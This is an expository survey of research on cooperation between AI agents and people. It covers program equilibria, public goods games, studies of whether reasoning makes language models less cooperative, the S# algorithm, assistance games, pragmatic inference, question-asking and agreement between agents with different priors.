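Critch's result needs no special cost function, but it requires the programs to be completely open to each other, with a guarantee that the code each one reads is the code the other will run. The budget limits the length of the proof rather than the time taken to find it, and a simple search through every text of up to $k$ characters takes exponentially longer as $k$ grows. Two FairBots will defect on each other if $k$ is too small, and Critch gives no figure for how large it has to be. A shortage of compute prevents cooperation here, whereas in the repeated game the cost of memory makes it possible. Agents built on language models face a further obstacle, since nobody knows how to turn a large network's weights into a short proof of what it will do.

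A person can't take part on equal terms. Critch calls reading each other's source code an extreme scenario for two humans but trivial for computers. A human dispatcher at the loading bay has no source code to show, so FairBot would find no proof that she would cooperate, and it would defect however good her intentions were. She could write a program to decide for her and hand over its code, but she would then be unable to change her mind. Unless she does this, two firms' programs could share the bay with each other every morning but not with her.

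## Whether more reasoning makes a machine more cooperative

In theory, extra computation can help cooperation or destroy it. Most AI agents that people now deal with are language models, and two studies in 2025 found that reasoning makes these models more selfish. Results from 2026 suggest that the amount of reasoning matters less than how developers trained the model and how experimenters set up the game.

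### The public goods game

Many of these experiments use the *public goods game*, which extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. Suppose four delivery firms share a yard full of potholes. Each firm's program has $100 and must either spend it all on repairs or keep it, with no information about the others' choices. Every dollar spent on repairs saves the firms two dollars in total, and they share the savings equally.

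| How many of the other three pay | Firm's total if it pays | Firm's total if it keeps its money |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | $100 |
| One | $100 | $150 |
| Two | $150 | $200 |
| All three | $200 | $250 |

A firm ends up $50 better off by keeping its money, whatever the others do. If all four programs keep the money for this reason, each firm has $100, but each would have had $200 if all had paid. A *free rider* is a player that keeps its money and benefits from what the others pay.

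In general, if each of $N$ players starts with $e$, player $i$ contributes $c_i$, and the group multiplies the contributions by $\alpha$, player $i$ receives

$$\pi_i = (e - c_i) + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j.$$

Each dollar contributed returns $\alpha/N$ dollars to the contributor, which is 50 cents in the yard example. When $\alpha$ is between 1 and $N$, contributing helps the group but costs the contributor money.

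### Reasoning and selfishness in the 2025 studies

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a single round of this game, with groups of four and doubled contributions as in the yard, in 100 trials per condition. When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed 96% of the time. When it had to split the decision into smaller questions and work through them, its cooperation fell by about 60% with five or six steps. With fifteen steps it contributed only 33% of the time, so most of the fall came within the first five or six. Asking the model to reflect on its first decision and choose again cut cooperation by 57.7%.

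GPT-4o wrote the intermediate questions itself. In one five-step trial, it clarified the objective, analysed the consequences of cooperating and of defecting, and compared them. The final step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". This introduced a selfish goal, so cooperation may have fallen partly because of what the model reasoned about, not only because of how long it reasoned.

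Li and Shirado also compared four developers' models with and without built-in reasoning. The table shows how often each model cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and the average share it gave away in the *dictator game*, where one player splits a sum with another who has no say.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Share given in dictator game |
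|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → same model with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

Reasoning was associated with less cooperation in every pair, but the size of the difference varied greatly. The first three pairs compare models with different training, while the Claude pair compares the same model with extended thinking off and on. With thinking on, its cooperation in the first two games was only four and six percentage points lower.

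In groups of four that mixed GPT-4o and o1, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners over ten rounds by free-riding on them, and GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups. A model can therefore earn more than its partners but less than it would have in a more cooperative group.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which players could enforce cooperation through rewards and punishments. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and a group that did not. The agents then decided how much to contribute to their group, which multiplied the total by 1.6 and divided it equally among its members. Agents in the group that allowed rewards and punishments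 received another 20 tokens to spend on them. A reward cost the giver one token and gave the recipient one, while a punishment cost the giver one token and took three from the recipient. Agents could see what the others had done, but the researchers shuffled their names every round and allowed no messages.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share contributing 5 tokens or fewer | Average payoff per round |
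|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

All four models without built-in reasoning contributed more than the reasoning models. People in the earlier experiment that inspired the design contributed 18.3 tokens on average, close to Llama's figure. But they used punishments more than rewards, while every model did the opposite.

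The results for o3-mini do not fit the paper's title, because the model's average contribution rose with each increase in reasoning effort, although the high-effort figure comes from a single run. Its payoffs fell at the same time, as the agents used more punishments relative to rewards.

### What newer models do

Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and results from 2026 do not show a general decline in cooperation. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In the ten games about cooperation, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer explained more of this variation than its size, generation or reasoning ability.

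The cooperation rate fell from 50.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Both companies added reasoning to their models between these releases, so reasoning alone can't explain the two trends. Two models also played both with and without reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it, while Claude Haiku 4.5's two rates differed by only half a percentage point.

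*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared two generations of models over 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Average cooperation ranged from 43% to 57% for the older models and from 52% to 57% for the newer ones, which can reason at length. The newer models' cooperation depended heavily on how their partner played, averaging 91% with a generous partner and 18% with an extortionate one. The extortionate partner cooperated just enough to give the models a reason to cooperate, while never earning less than they did.

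The two generations of models differ in training data, size and safety tuning as well as in reasoning, as de Melo and colleagues acknowledge. In the main runs, they also asked the newer models, but not the older ones, to explain every decision. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

The newer models also differed in the last round, when a partner can no longer retaliate. With generous partners, GPT-5.2 always defected in that round and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated. Gemini 3's choice depended mainly on the partner's reputation. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in round 9 and never in round 10, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10. All these models can presumably keep track of ten or twenty rounds, so miscounting is unlikely to explain the differences. If the human dispatcher at the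 loading bay is worried about a defection on the last morning, knowing which model the agent uses would be more informative than knowing its compute budget.

The content of a model's reasoning may affect cooperation more than the amount. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) tested seven openly available models in four repeated games of up to 500 rounds, varying how many past rounds the agents could see. A longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 21% when it could see 80. Removing the step-by-step reasoning often made the decline smaller, which supports the 2025 studies.

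But the researchers also found that a different kind of reasoning, about the long-term future, could restore cooperation. They trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of this reasoning in the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation then rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in all four games, three of which were not in the training examples. The researchers had selected the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate regardless of its reasoning.

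Before each model played the prisoner's dilemma in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), it received a score for how similar it was to its partner. With higher reasoning effort, the models' choices followed the paper's formal model of similarity more closely. Such reasoning can favour either cooperating or defecting, depending on the score. Suppose, for illustration, that the score is the probability that both programs at the loading bay will choose alike. If a program treats its own choice as evidence about its partner's, then at 80% its expected payoff is 2.4 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting. At 60%, the expected payoffs are 1.8 and 2.6, which favours defecting.

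Some models also fail to cooperate when they lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) assigned tasks to ten copies of a model and told them all to maximise the group's revenue. The tasks required information held by other copies, which could share it at no loss to themselves. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of the tasks possible with perfect cooperation, compared with 50% for the weaker o3-mini and 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are also reasoning models.

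Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to test whether models were unwilling or unable to cooperate. When software answered every request for information, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could ask for information and complete tasks. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%, so the problem was in sharing information. The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. It answered about 95% of requests in the ordinary game but reached only 17% of the maximum when software made the requests. Automating one side may have changed how that model behaved.

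### Four explanations

Four things could explain why reasoning models cooperated less in 2025: the extra computation itself, the training that turns a model into a reasoning model, recall of textbook game theory, and the wording of the prompts.

Extra computation alone is unlikely to explain why cooperation fell from 96% with GPT-4o to 20% with o1. If it were the cause, a single model's cooperation should fall steadily as its budget grows. GPT-4o's cooperation did fall, but it levelled off after five or six steps. o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, and switching on thinking made little difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the prisoner's dilemma or to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 in Affonso's games.

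Training seems to explain the large differences between models better than the amount of reasoning does. De Melo and colleagues also used a *harmony game*, in which cooperating pays more whatever the other player does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the newer ones always did. The newer models still outperformed the older ones when the researchers reduced their thinking, so they probably gained some of this ability in training, though not necessarily from training for reasoning. Developers also train models in how to treat people, which may be why cooperation differs so much from one company to another.

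A model may also defect because it recognises the game and recalls the standard answer. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, builds a theory on this idea. He writes a person's choice as

$$y_{\text{human}} = y_{\text{strategic}} + \delta,$$

where $y_{\text{strategic}}$ is the choice that classical theory recommends. He interprets $\delta$ as a sign of bounded computation, the gap between what an unbounded agent would choose and what a person with limited computation does choose. A language model has read the solutions to famous games, so it can retrieve the answer without computing it. Teo therefore expects $\delta$ to be close to zero for models in these games. In unfamiliar games a model has to compute, and he expects it to make errors of its own. For a reasoning model, these should depend on its token budget and on how much text it can take in at once.

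The reasons that models gave in *Corrupted by Reasoning* provide some support for the recall explanation. Agents whose contributions collapsed appealed to Nash equilibrium 32 percentage points more often than agents that became more cooperative. However, a model's stated reasons may not be what drove its choice.

Other evidence fits Teo's theory badly. In one study that he lists, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and people in 37%, so the model was further from the textbook answer than people. He also allows the classical recommendation to come from different theories in different games, which makes it easier to find one that matches whatever a model does. A one-shot public goods game is also a poor test of limited computation, because free-riding earns a player more whatever the others do. A player can work this out in one step, and reasoning further about the others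 doesn't change the best choice.

The wording of the prompt and other details of the set-up clearly matter. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96% of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas but only 8.3% of the time in Affonso's cooperation games. Its opponents' behaviour doesn't explain the gap, because it cooperated at most 18.5% of the time in any round of Affonso's games, even the first. Repetition doesn't explain it either, since the prospect of later rounds should encourage cooperation. The remaining differences include the choice of games, the payoffs and the wording. But when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their prompt as a story, Llama-3.3-70B still sustained cooperation and o1-mini still defected.

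An experiment could separate the four explanations by changing one thing at a time.

| Explanation | What the experimenter changes | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Only the number of thinking tokens, on one model | Cooperation changes steadily with the budget |
| Training for reasoning | The same model before and after that training, with equal token budgets | A gap remains at equal budgets |
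| Textbook recall | The payoffs, so that free-riding no longer pays | The model still free-rides |
| Wording | Several phrasings of the same rules | Reasoning has a different effect under each phrasing |

In the recall test, every dollar spent on the yard would save the firms five dollars instead of two. Each dollar would then return $1.25 to the firm that paid it, so even a selfish program should contribute. A program that recites the usual answer would keep its money. The newer models passed a similar test, the harmony game, but de Melo and colleagues did not try it on o1 or the other reasoning models from the 2025 studies.

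Changing only the amount of computation takes some care. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret the words "some" and "or", limits or extends a model's thinking while keeping its weights and prompt template fixed. Turning thinking on or off is a less exact test because the switch can also change the template. De Melo and colleagues call for a similar experiment on cooperation that tests one fixed model at a range of reasoning budgets.

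### Quick decisions in people

Li and Shirado borrowed their title from a human study by David Rand and colleagues. In that study, people who decided faster in a public goods game were more likely to contribute. Rand's team concluded that people may cooperate by intuition and become more selfish when they reflect. Speed alone is weak evidence for this, because people who find a choice easy may decide quickly whatever they choose. In 2017, 21 laboratories jointly repeated a version of the experiment that put some people under time pressure. The pressure made almost no difference to contributions when they counted everyone who took part.

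The human result is therefore a poor basis for predicting how reasoning will affect a machine's cooperation. Li and Shirado point out that a machine could show the opposite pattern if it identified the immediate gain from free-riding right away and the longer-term value of cooperating only after more reasoning.

### A simple algorithm that cooperates with people

A machine can also cooperate well without much reasoning about its partner. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperating with Machines*, developed an algorithm called S# (pronounced "S sharp") for repeated games between two players. It has no elaborate model of the other player and doesn't reason about what that player thinks of it. Before the game, it uses the rules to compute a set of simple strategies, which the researchers call experts. It then repeats a short cycle:

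1. It keeps the experts that could earn at least its *aspiration level*, the average payoff per round that it currently believes it can achieve.
2. From these, it prefers experts whose plans fit the partner's latest proposal.
3. It picks one expert, follows it for several rounds, and sends messages that describe what the expert intends to do.
4. It adjusts its aspiration level in line with the payoffs it has received.

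Suppose the aspiration level is 2.5 in the loading-bay game, where mutual cooperation yields 3 and mutual defection yields 1. S# would discard an expert that could never do better than mutual defection, but could keep one that aims for mutual cooperation. If the dispatcher proposed that they each keep to their half of the slot, S# would favour an expert with that plan.

Crandall and colleagues ran three studies with 220 participants. In the last, 66 people played three games, including the prisoner's dilemma, on a computer without being told whether their partner was a person or S#. Without messages, people did not often cooperate with either kind of partner. When players could choose from a fixed list of messages, mutual cooperation doubled with both kinds, and S# did about as well with people as people did with each other. Many participants could not tell S# from a human player.

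The messages worked because S# chooses between strategies that are easy to put into words, and it usually did what it said it would. Most learning algorithms can't describe their plans this way. A language model can easily write such a description, but its stated plan may not match what it later does. The human studies covered only five games, so S# may do less well in settings where a few stock messages can't express a plan.

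Two copies of S# cooperated more than two people did. Once both players were cooperating, S# rarely stopped, whereas many people defected and almost always earned less as a result. Many people also broke their promises. Crandall and colleagues estimate that two people would have cooperated almost as much as two copies of S# if they had kept their promises and kept cooperating once both had started.

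## Helping and agreeing with a person when the best response cannot be computed

A machine whose only goal is to help a person has no reason to free-ride or to defect in the last round, but it can still fail her. It has to learn what she wants while deciding how to act in the meantime, and the best way to do both is usually far too hard to compute. Designers therefore use shortcuts, and the choice of shortcut affects how a person can best get help from the machine.

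### The assistance game

An *assistance game* is a game in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows at the start. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace the idea to papers from 2014 and 2016. In their version, chance first picks a goal $\theta$ from a known distribution. At each step $t$, the person and the assistant each take an action, and both receive the same reward $R_t$, which depends on the situation, the two actions and the goal. The person can take $\theta$ into account, but the assistant can use only the history of the game so far. Together they try to maximise

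$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_T\big],$$

where $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are their policies and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

The reward depends on the true goal, not on the person's approval, so the assistant gains nothing by merely looking helpful. It gains by learning more about the goal when this improves its later actions. The person also gains by acting in ways that reveal the goal.

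To play the game perfectly, the assistant has to consider how each action might change its beliefs, what it would then do, and what it would learn from that. Suppose it is helping someone cook and knows she wants one of two dishes. Its belief is a single number, the probability that she wants the first. With twenty dishes, the belief is nineteen numbers, and every action by either party can change all of them. If each party has ten possible actions, there are 100 combinations at each step and ten billion over five steps. No known method solves such problems efficiently in general.

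### How close an efficient algorithm can get

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., July 2026) shows how much of the best possible performance an efficient algorithm can guarantee in a repeated game. In each round, the person sees that round's goal and acts. The assistant sees her action but not the goal, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1. Even with ten possible goals and ten actions for each party, there are $10^{20}$ pairs of policies.

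They measure success by *assistance regret*. After $T$ rounds with goals $\theta^{(1)}, \dots, \theta^{(T)}$, it is

$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)}).$$

The first sum is the total that the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned. The two parties are trying to match a fraction $\alpha$ of that total, and the second sum is what they earned.

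Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both parties with $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, and prove that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If the best pair would have earned 900 points in 1,000 rounds, the two parties can expect at least 569 points minus the total regret. The regret may shrink slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, reducing the average to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds, or 100 times as many if the parties agree beforehand on a code that lets the person signal a complete new policy to the assistant.

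A small example shows where the 63% comes from. Suppose the person wants one of six equally likely dishes and can communicate only by pressing one of two buttons. The assistant can fetch one of three kits of ingredients. Kit A covers dishes 1 to 3, kit B covers dishes 4 to 6, and kit C covers dishes 2 to 5. The person and the assistant have to assign a kit to each button. A and B together cover all six dishes. A *greedy* method, which always adds the kit that covers the most new dishes, starts with C and covers only five.

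With $k$ buttons, each greedy choice closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap to the best total. The gap left at the end is at most $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of that total, which is always less than $1/e$, or 37%. In 1998 Uriel Feige proved that no efficient method can guarantee better for covering problems of this kind, unless P = NP. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that assistance games include these problems, so the same limit applies. For the repeated game, their proof assumes, as most computer scientists believe, that random choices don't make every problem in NP quick to solve (RP ≠ NP).

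The limit would remain even if one planner chose both parties' policies, so it does not come from misunderstanding. It is also a worst case, so the 63% does not predict how well any particular assistant will do. The greedy method covers 83% of the dishes in the example, and many everyday tasks may be easier still.

The positive result depends on several assumptions:

- **The goals don't react to how the parties play.** If an opponent could pick each goal after studying the earlier rounds, then in some games with three goals and two signals the parties would fall behind the best fixed pair by at least a sixth of a point per round, however long they played.
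- **The assistant sees the reward after every round.** A real assistant may never find out whether it helped.
- **Both parties follow set algorithms.** The assistant's needs only its list of actions and the rewards it has seen. The person's repeatedly solves an approximate version of the joint planning problem, which nobody would do while cooking.
- **The number of goals is manageable.** The running time grows as a fixed power of this number, so the method is of no use when the goals are too numerous to list.

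### Approximating a very large set of goals

Laidlaw and colleagues gave up guarantees to handle far more goals. They built an assistance game in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubes. The person sees a blueprint of a house and the assistant does not. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier work.

The assistant AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict, from the history of the game, how likely each of ten block types is at each of the 1,100 locations in the grid. This takes 11,000 numbers, rather than a probability for each possible house. Some information is lost, because separate predictions can't represent that the walls will be either all brick or all wood. But the game rewards correct blocks one at a time, so separate predictions are enough to judge the immediate value of placing a block. The network also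 predicts the person's next action. A tree search uses both predictions to explore some of the possible futures, and the network is trained to choose the same actions as the search.

The researchers first tested the assistant with a simulated person on houses it had not seen in training. They compared it with an assistant trained with PPO, a standard trial-and-error learning method. The PPO assistant mostly learned to do nothing because its early guesses were usually wrong.

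| Assistant | House completed | Building actions by the simulated person | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search while playing | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

Turning off the search during play made no difference. The heavy computation happened during training, so the trained assistant can run on little compute.

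The assistant's performance also depends on its partner model, the simulated person it trains with. Assistants did worst when this simulated person chose nearly optimal actions, as in the Boltzmann model, and best when it combined imitation of real players with some search.

Sixteen people then each built a house four times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. In one game it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. The study was small, and nobody knows how far AssistanceZero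 falls short of the best possible assistant.

### Literal and pragmatic assistants

An assistant can also learn more from each action by considering why the person chose it. How far it takes this reasoning is its recursion depth, and greater depth can backfire. Suppose the cook is equally likely to want soup or salad, and she asks for one ingredient, tomato. Soup needs only tomato, while a salad can start with tomato or lettuce.

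A *literal* assistant assumes that she chose an ingredient that suits her dish, without thinking about what the assistant would make of it. Someone who wants soup always asks for tomato, and someone who wants salad does so half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of soup is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

A *pragmatic* assistant assumes that she is teaching it, so that she chose the ingredient that best reveals her dish. It reasons that she would have asked for lettuce if she wanted salad, so it is certain that she wants soup. If she was not teaching, it will be wrong a third of the time when it hears "tomato". At these odds both assistants would start on the soup, but the literal one still has a reason to check because it is not certain.

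The literal assistant has a problem of its own, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, call an inference ceiling. If $b$ is the probability it gives to soup beforehand, then after "tomato" the probability rises only to

$$\frac{2b}{1+b},$$

even if it assumes that the person never makes a mistake. When $b$ is below a third, the result is below a half. The assistant then makes salad whichever ingredient she asks for, and she has no way to get soup. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a robot that puts up the wrong block structure for the same reason.

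Their method, published in July 2026, overcomes this with four models, each built on the one before:

1. A person acts as if she were alone. For soup she asks for tomato, and for salad she asks for either ingredient.
2. A literal assistant interprets her on that basis.
3. A person who expects the literal assistant picks the ingredient that will get the best help from it. For salad, she now asks for lettuce.
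4. A pragmatic assistant interprets her on that basis, so "tomato" means soup.

The method saves computation by planning as if the assistant will know the goal for certain after the current step. This is too optimistic in most assistance games, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that it gives an exactly optimal solution in *action-separable* games, where the two parties can each work out the same unambiguous match between actions and goals. One action then reveals the goal, and further levels of reasoning are unnecessary. The soup example has this property, but a kitchen with ten dishes and two ingredients does not, because a request for one of two ingredients can't identify which of ten dishes the person wants. The paper's experiment, in which the parties build with blocks, is also simple.

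The pragmatic assistant's advantage depends on the person teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse, taking a teacher literally or assuming that a literal person is teaching. They proved that in any game with shared payoffs the four combinations rank as follows, from best to worst (ties are possible):

1. Pragmatic assistant, teaching person
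2. Literal assistant, teaching person
3. Literal assistant, literal person
4. Pragmatic assistant, literal person

Each assistant is the best response to the kind of person it assumes. With a person who teaches, the assistant that expects teaching therefore does at least as well as the literal one, and with a literal person, the literal assistant does at least as well as the one that expects teaching. Teaching also never makes a person do worse with a literal assistant. Together, these results prove that taking a teacher literally is never worse than expecting a literal person to teach.

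This doesn't mean a designer should always choose the literal assistant. Suppose only 30% of meals are soup. The table shows how often each assistant makes the right dish.

| | Literal person | Teaching person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal assistant | 70% | 70% |
| Pragmatic assistant | 65% | 100% |

The results match Milli and Dragan's ranking, but the pragmatic assistant does better overall if more than one person in seven teaches. Which assistant is better depends on how many people teach and how bad each mistake is.

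Milli and Dragan's data from 60 people favour the literal robot more strongly than their proof does. Each person moved through a grid of coloured tiles, and a simulated robot tried to infer from the route which colours were safe. The literal people earned points only for their own moves, while the teachers also earned points if another person learned from watching them. The pragmatic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers, as the theory predicts. With the teachers, the pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal robot, but this difference was not statistically significant.

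The pragmatic robot did better than the literal robot with simulated teachers, so real teachers must differ from the teaching model. About 30% of the real teachers fit the literal model better than the teaching model. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mix of teachers, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points. That drop was too small to put it behind the literal robot, and its other errors remain unexplained.

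An assistant can allow for both kinds of people. At even odds, one that assumes half of all cooks teach would give soup a probability of 80% after "tomato", so it would still have a reason to check. When Milli and Dragan gave their pragmatic robot a mixed model like this, the model predicted people's moves much more accurately, but the robot did no better. A model can become more accurate on moves whose meaning is already obvious and still be wrong about the ambiguous ones.

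Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do and so gives them more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate. This argument is strong when the robot starts out doubting the person's true goal, as in the 30% example, but weaker when people don't know that the robot will treat their choices as signals. The participants in Milli and Dragan's study were teaching another person, and people may teach machines differently.

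### When to ask instead of computing

An assistant with a limited budget can also ask what the person wants. The earlier rule for valuing a computation applies to questions too. The assistant should ask if it expects the answer to improve its action by more than the loss from interrupting the person. Suppose the right dish is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. After "tomato", the literal assistant expects 6.7 if it starts on the soup at once, and 10 minus the loss from interrupting the cook if it asks first, so it should ask unless that loss exceeds 3.3. The pragmatic assistant is already certain, so it sees no value in asking and never discovers its mistake.

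If two goals fit the person's behaviour equally well, an agent can't tell which is right by computing more, but it might by asking a question. Choosing a good question also takes computation. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a cooperative version of Battleship. A Captain has limited numbers of shots and questions to hit ships hidden on an 8×8 board. On each turn, the Captain either fires at a square or asks a Spotter, who can see the whole board, a yes-or-no question.

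The researchers' method keeps a sample of boards that fit everything the Captain knows. A language model suggests questions and translates each into a short program, which the method runs on the sampled boards to see how often the answer would be yes. If $p$ is the probability of a true "yes" and the Spotter gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected information gain in bits is

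$$H\big(\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)p\big) - H(\varepsilon),$$

where $H(x)$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $x$. A question that splits the boards in half is worth one bit if the Spotter is always right, and only 0.53 bits if the Spotter is wrong 10% of the time. If the answer is 90% likely to be yes, even a perfect Spotter's reply is worth just 0.47 bits.

The Captain then compares firing now with asking first and firing on the next turn. Suppose the best shot has a 40% chance of hitting, and the best question would raise this to 55% on average. If a hit next turn is worth as much as a hit now, the Captain should ask. If a hit next turn is worth only 70% as much, asking is worth 0.385 and firing 0.40, so the Captain should fire. The Captain plans only one turn ahead because planning a whole sequence of questions and shots would require planning over beliefs,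 which is intractable.

Llama-4-Scout, a weak language model, wasted 18.5% of its questions on things it could already have worked out. With the full method, its win rate rose from 8% to 82% against human players, and from 0% to 67% against GPT-5, then a leading model, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost. A rule for choosing questions and shots that takes little compute can therefore make up for a great deal of model computation. But Battleship suits the method unusually well, because a program can generate possible boards and check any answer against them. A person's goals are harder to list, and the game doesn't penalize interrupting the person, except by limiting the number of questions.

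### Proposals that a person can evaluate

Many assistants learn what people want by suggesting a change and waiting for them to accept or reject it. Someone who turns down a large rewrite of her computer code may dislike it, or she may not have time to check it. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model both reasons in a study from September 2026. The probability that she accepts is

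$$P(\text{accept}) = \sigma\big(\kappa\,[\Delta V - \rho\, g(d)]\big),$$

where $\Delta V$ is how much better the proposal is for her, $d$ is how far it departs from the current version, and $g(d)$ is the effort of evaluating a change of that size. The parameter $\rho$ sets how heavily this effort weighs on her and $\kappa$ how decisively she responds. The function $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability, with zero becoming 50%.

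An assistant that knew $\rho$ could choose the right size for its proposal. The table uses the paper's illustrative settings, in which the benefit grows in proportion to the size of the change and the effort grows with the square of the size. The last column is the Fisher information, which measures how much the assistant can expect to learn about $\rho$ from her answer.

| Size of change | Benefit to the person | Chance that she accepts | Information about $\rho$ |
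|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2% | 4.5 |

Small changes reveal little because the person can easily check them, whatever the value of $\rho$. Very large ones also reveal little because she will almost certainly reject them. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, she is more likely to reject the most informative proposal than accept it. An assistant that only tries to get its next proposal accepted will therefore be slow to learn what she can evaluate.

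The paper's planner looks two proposals ahead and considers what it would learn from each possible answer. In simulations, it beat planners that ignored the effort of evaluating proposals or looked only one proposal ahead, as long as that effort was the main obstacle. No real people took part. People may lose patience with an assistant that makes proposals it expects them to reject, but the model's only penalty for a rejection is the lost turn.

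### Agreeing when beliefs differ

Assistance games assume that both parties start with the same *prior*, meaning the same probabilities before they see any evidence. The economist Robert Aumann proved that if two rational agents share a prior and their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal.

Suppose a dispatcher and a delivery program both start with a 50% estimate that a bridge is open. Each then gets a report from a separate source that is right 80% of the time. Her report is "open", so she moves to 80%, and the program's is "closed", so it moves to 20%. When they exchange estimates, each can infer the other's report. The two reports cancel out, and both return to 50%. If she had started at 90% instead, the exchange would return her to 90% and the program to 50%, so they would still disagree despite having the same evidence.

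Two agents with a shared prior can agree after relatively few messages, even when the task is complex. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proved that their estimates can come within $\varepsilon$ of each other, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, after a number of messages proportional to $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1, this is about 1,000 messages (ignoring constants), regardless of how many situations are possible.

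Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops the assumption of a shared prior. For two agents and one task with $D$ possible states, the number of messages is at most of the order of

$$D + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}.$$

The agents first exchange messages until a single prior could account for both sets of beliefs. This step is the source of $D$. They then adopt that prior and proceed much as in Aaronson's method. If the states were the possible orders for the van's twelve parcels, $D$ would be 479,001,600, compared with 10,000 for the second term.

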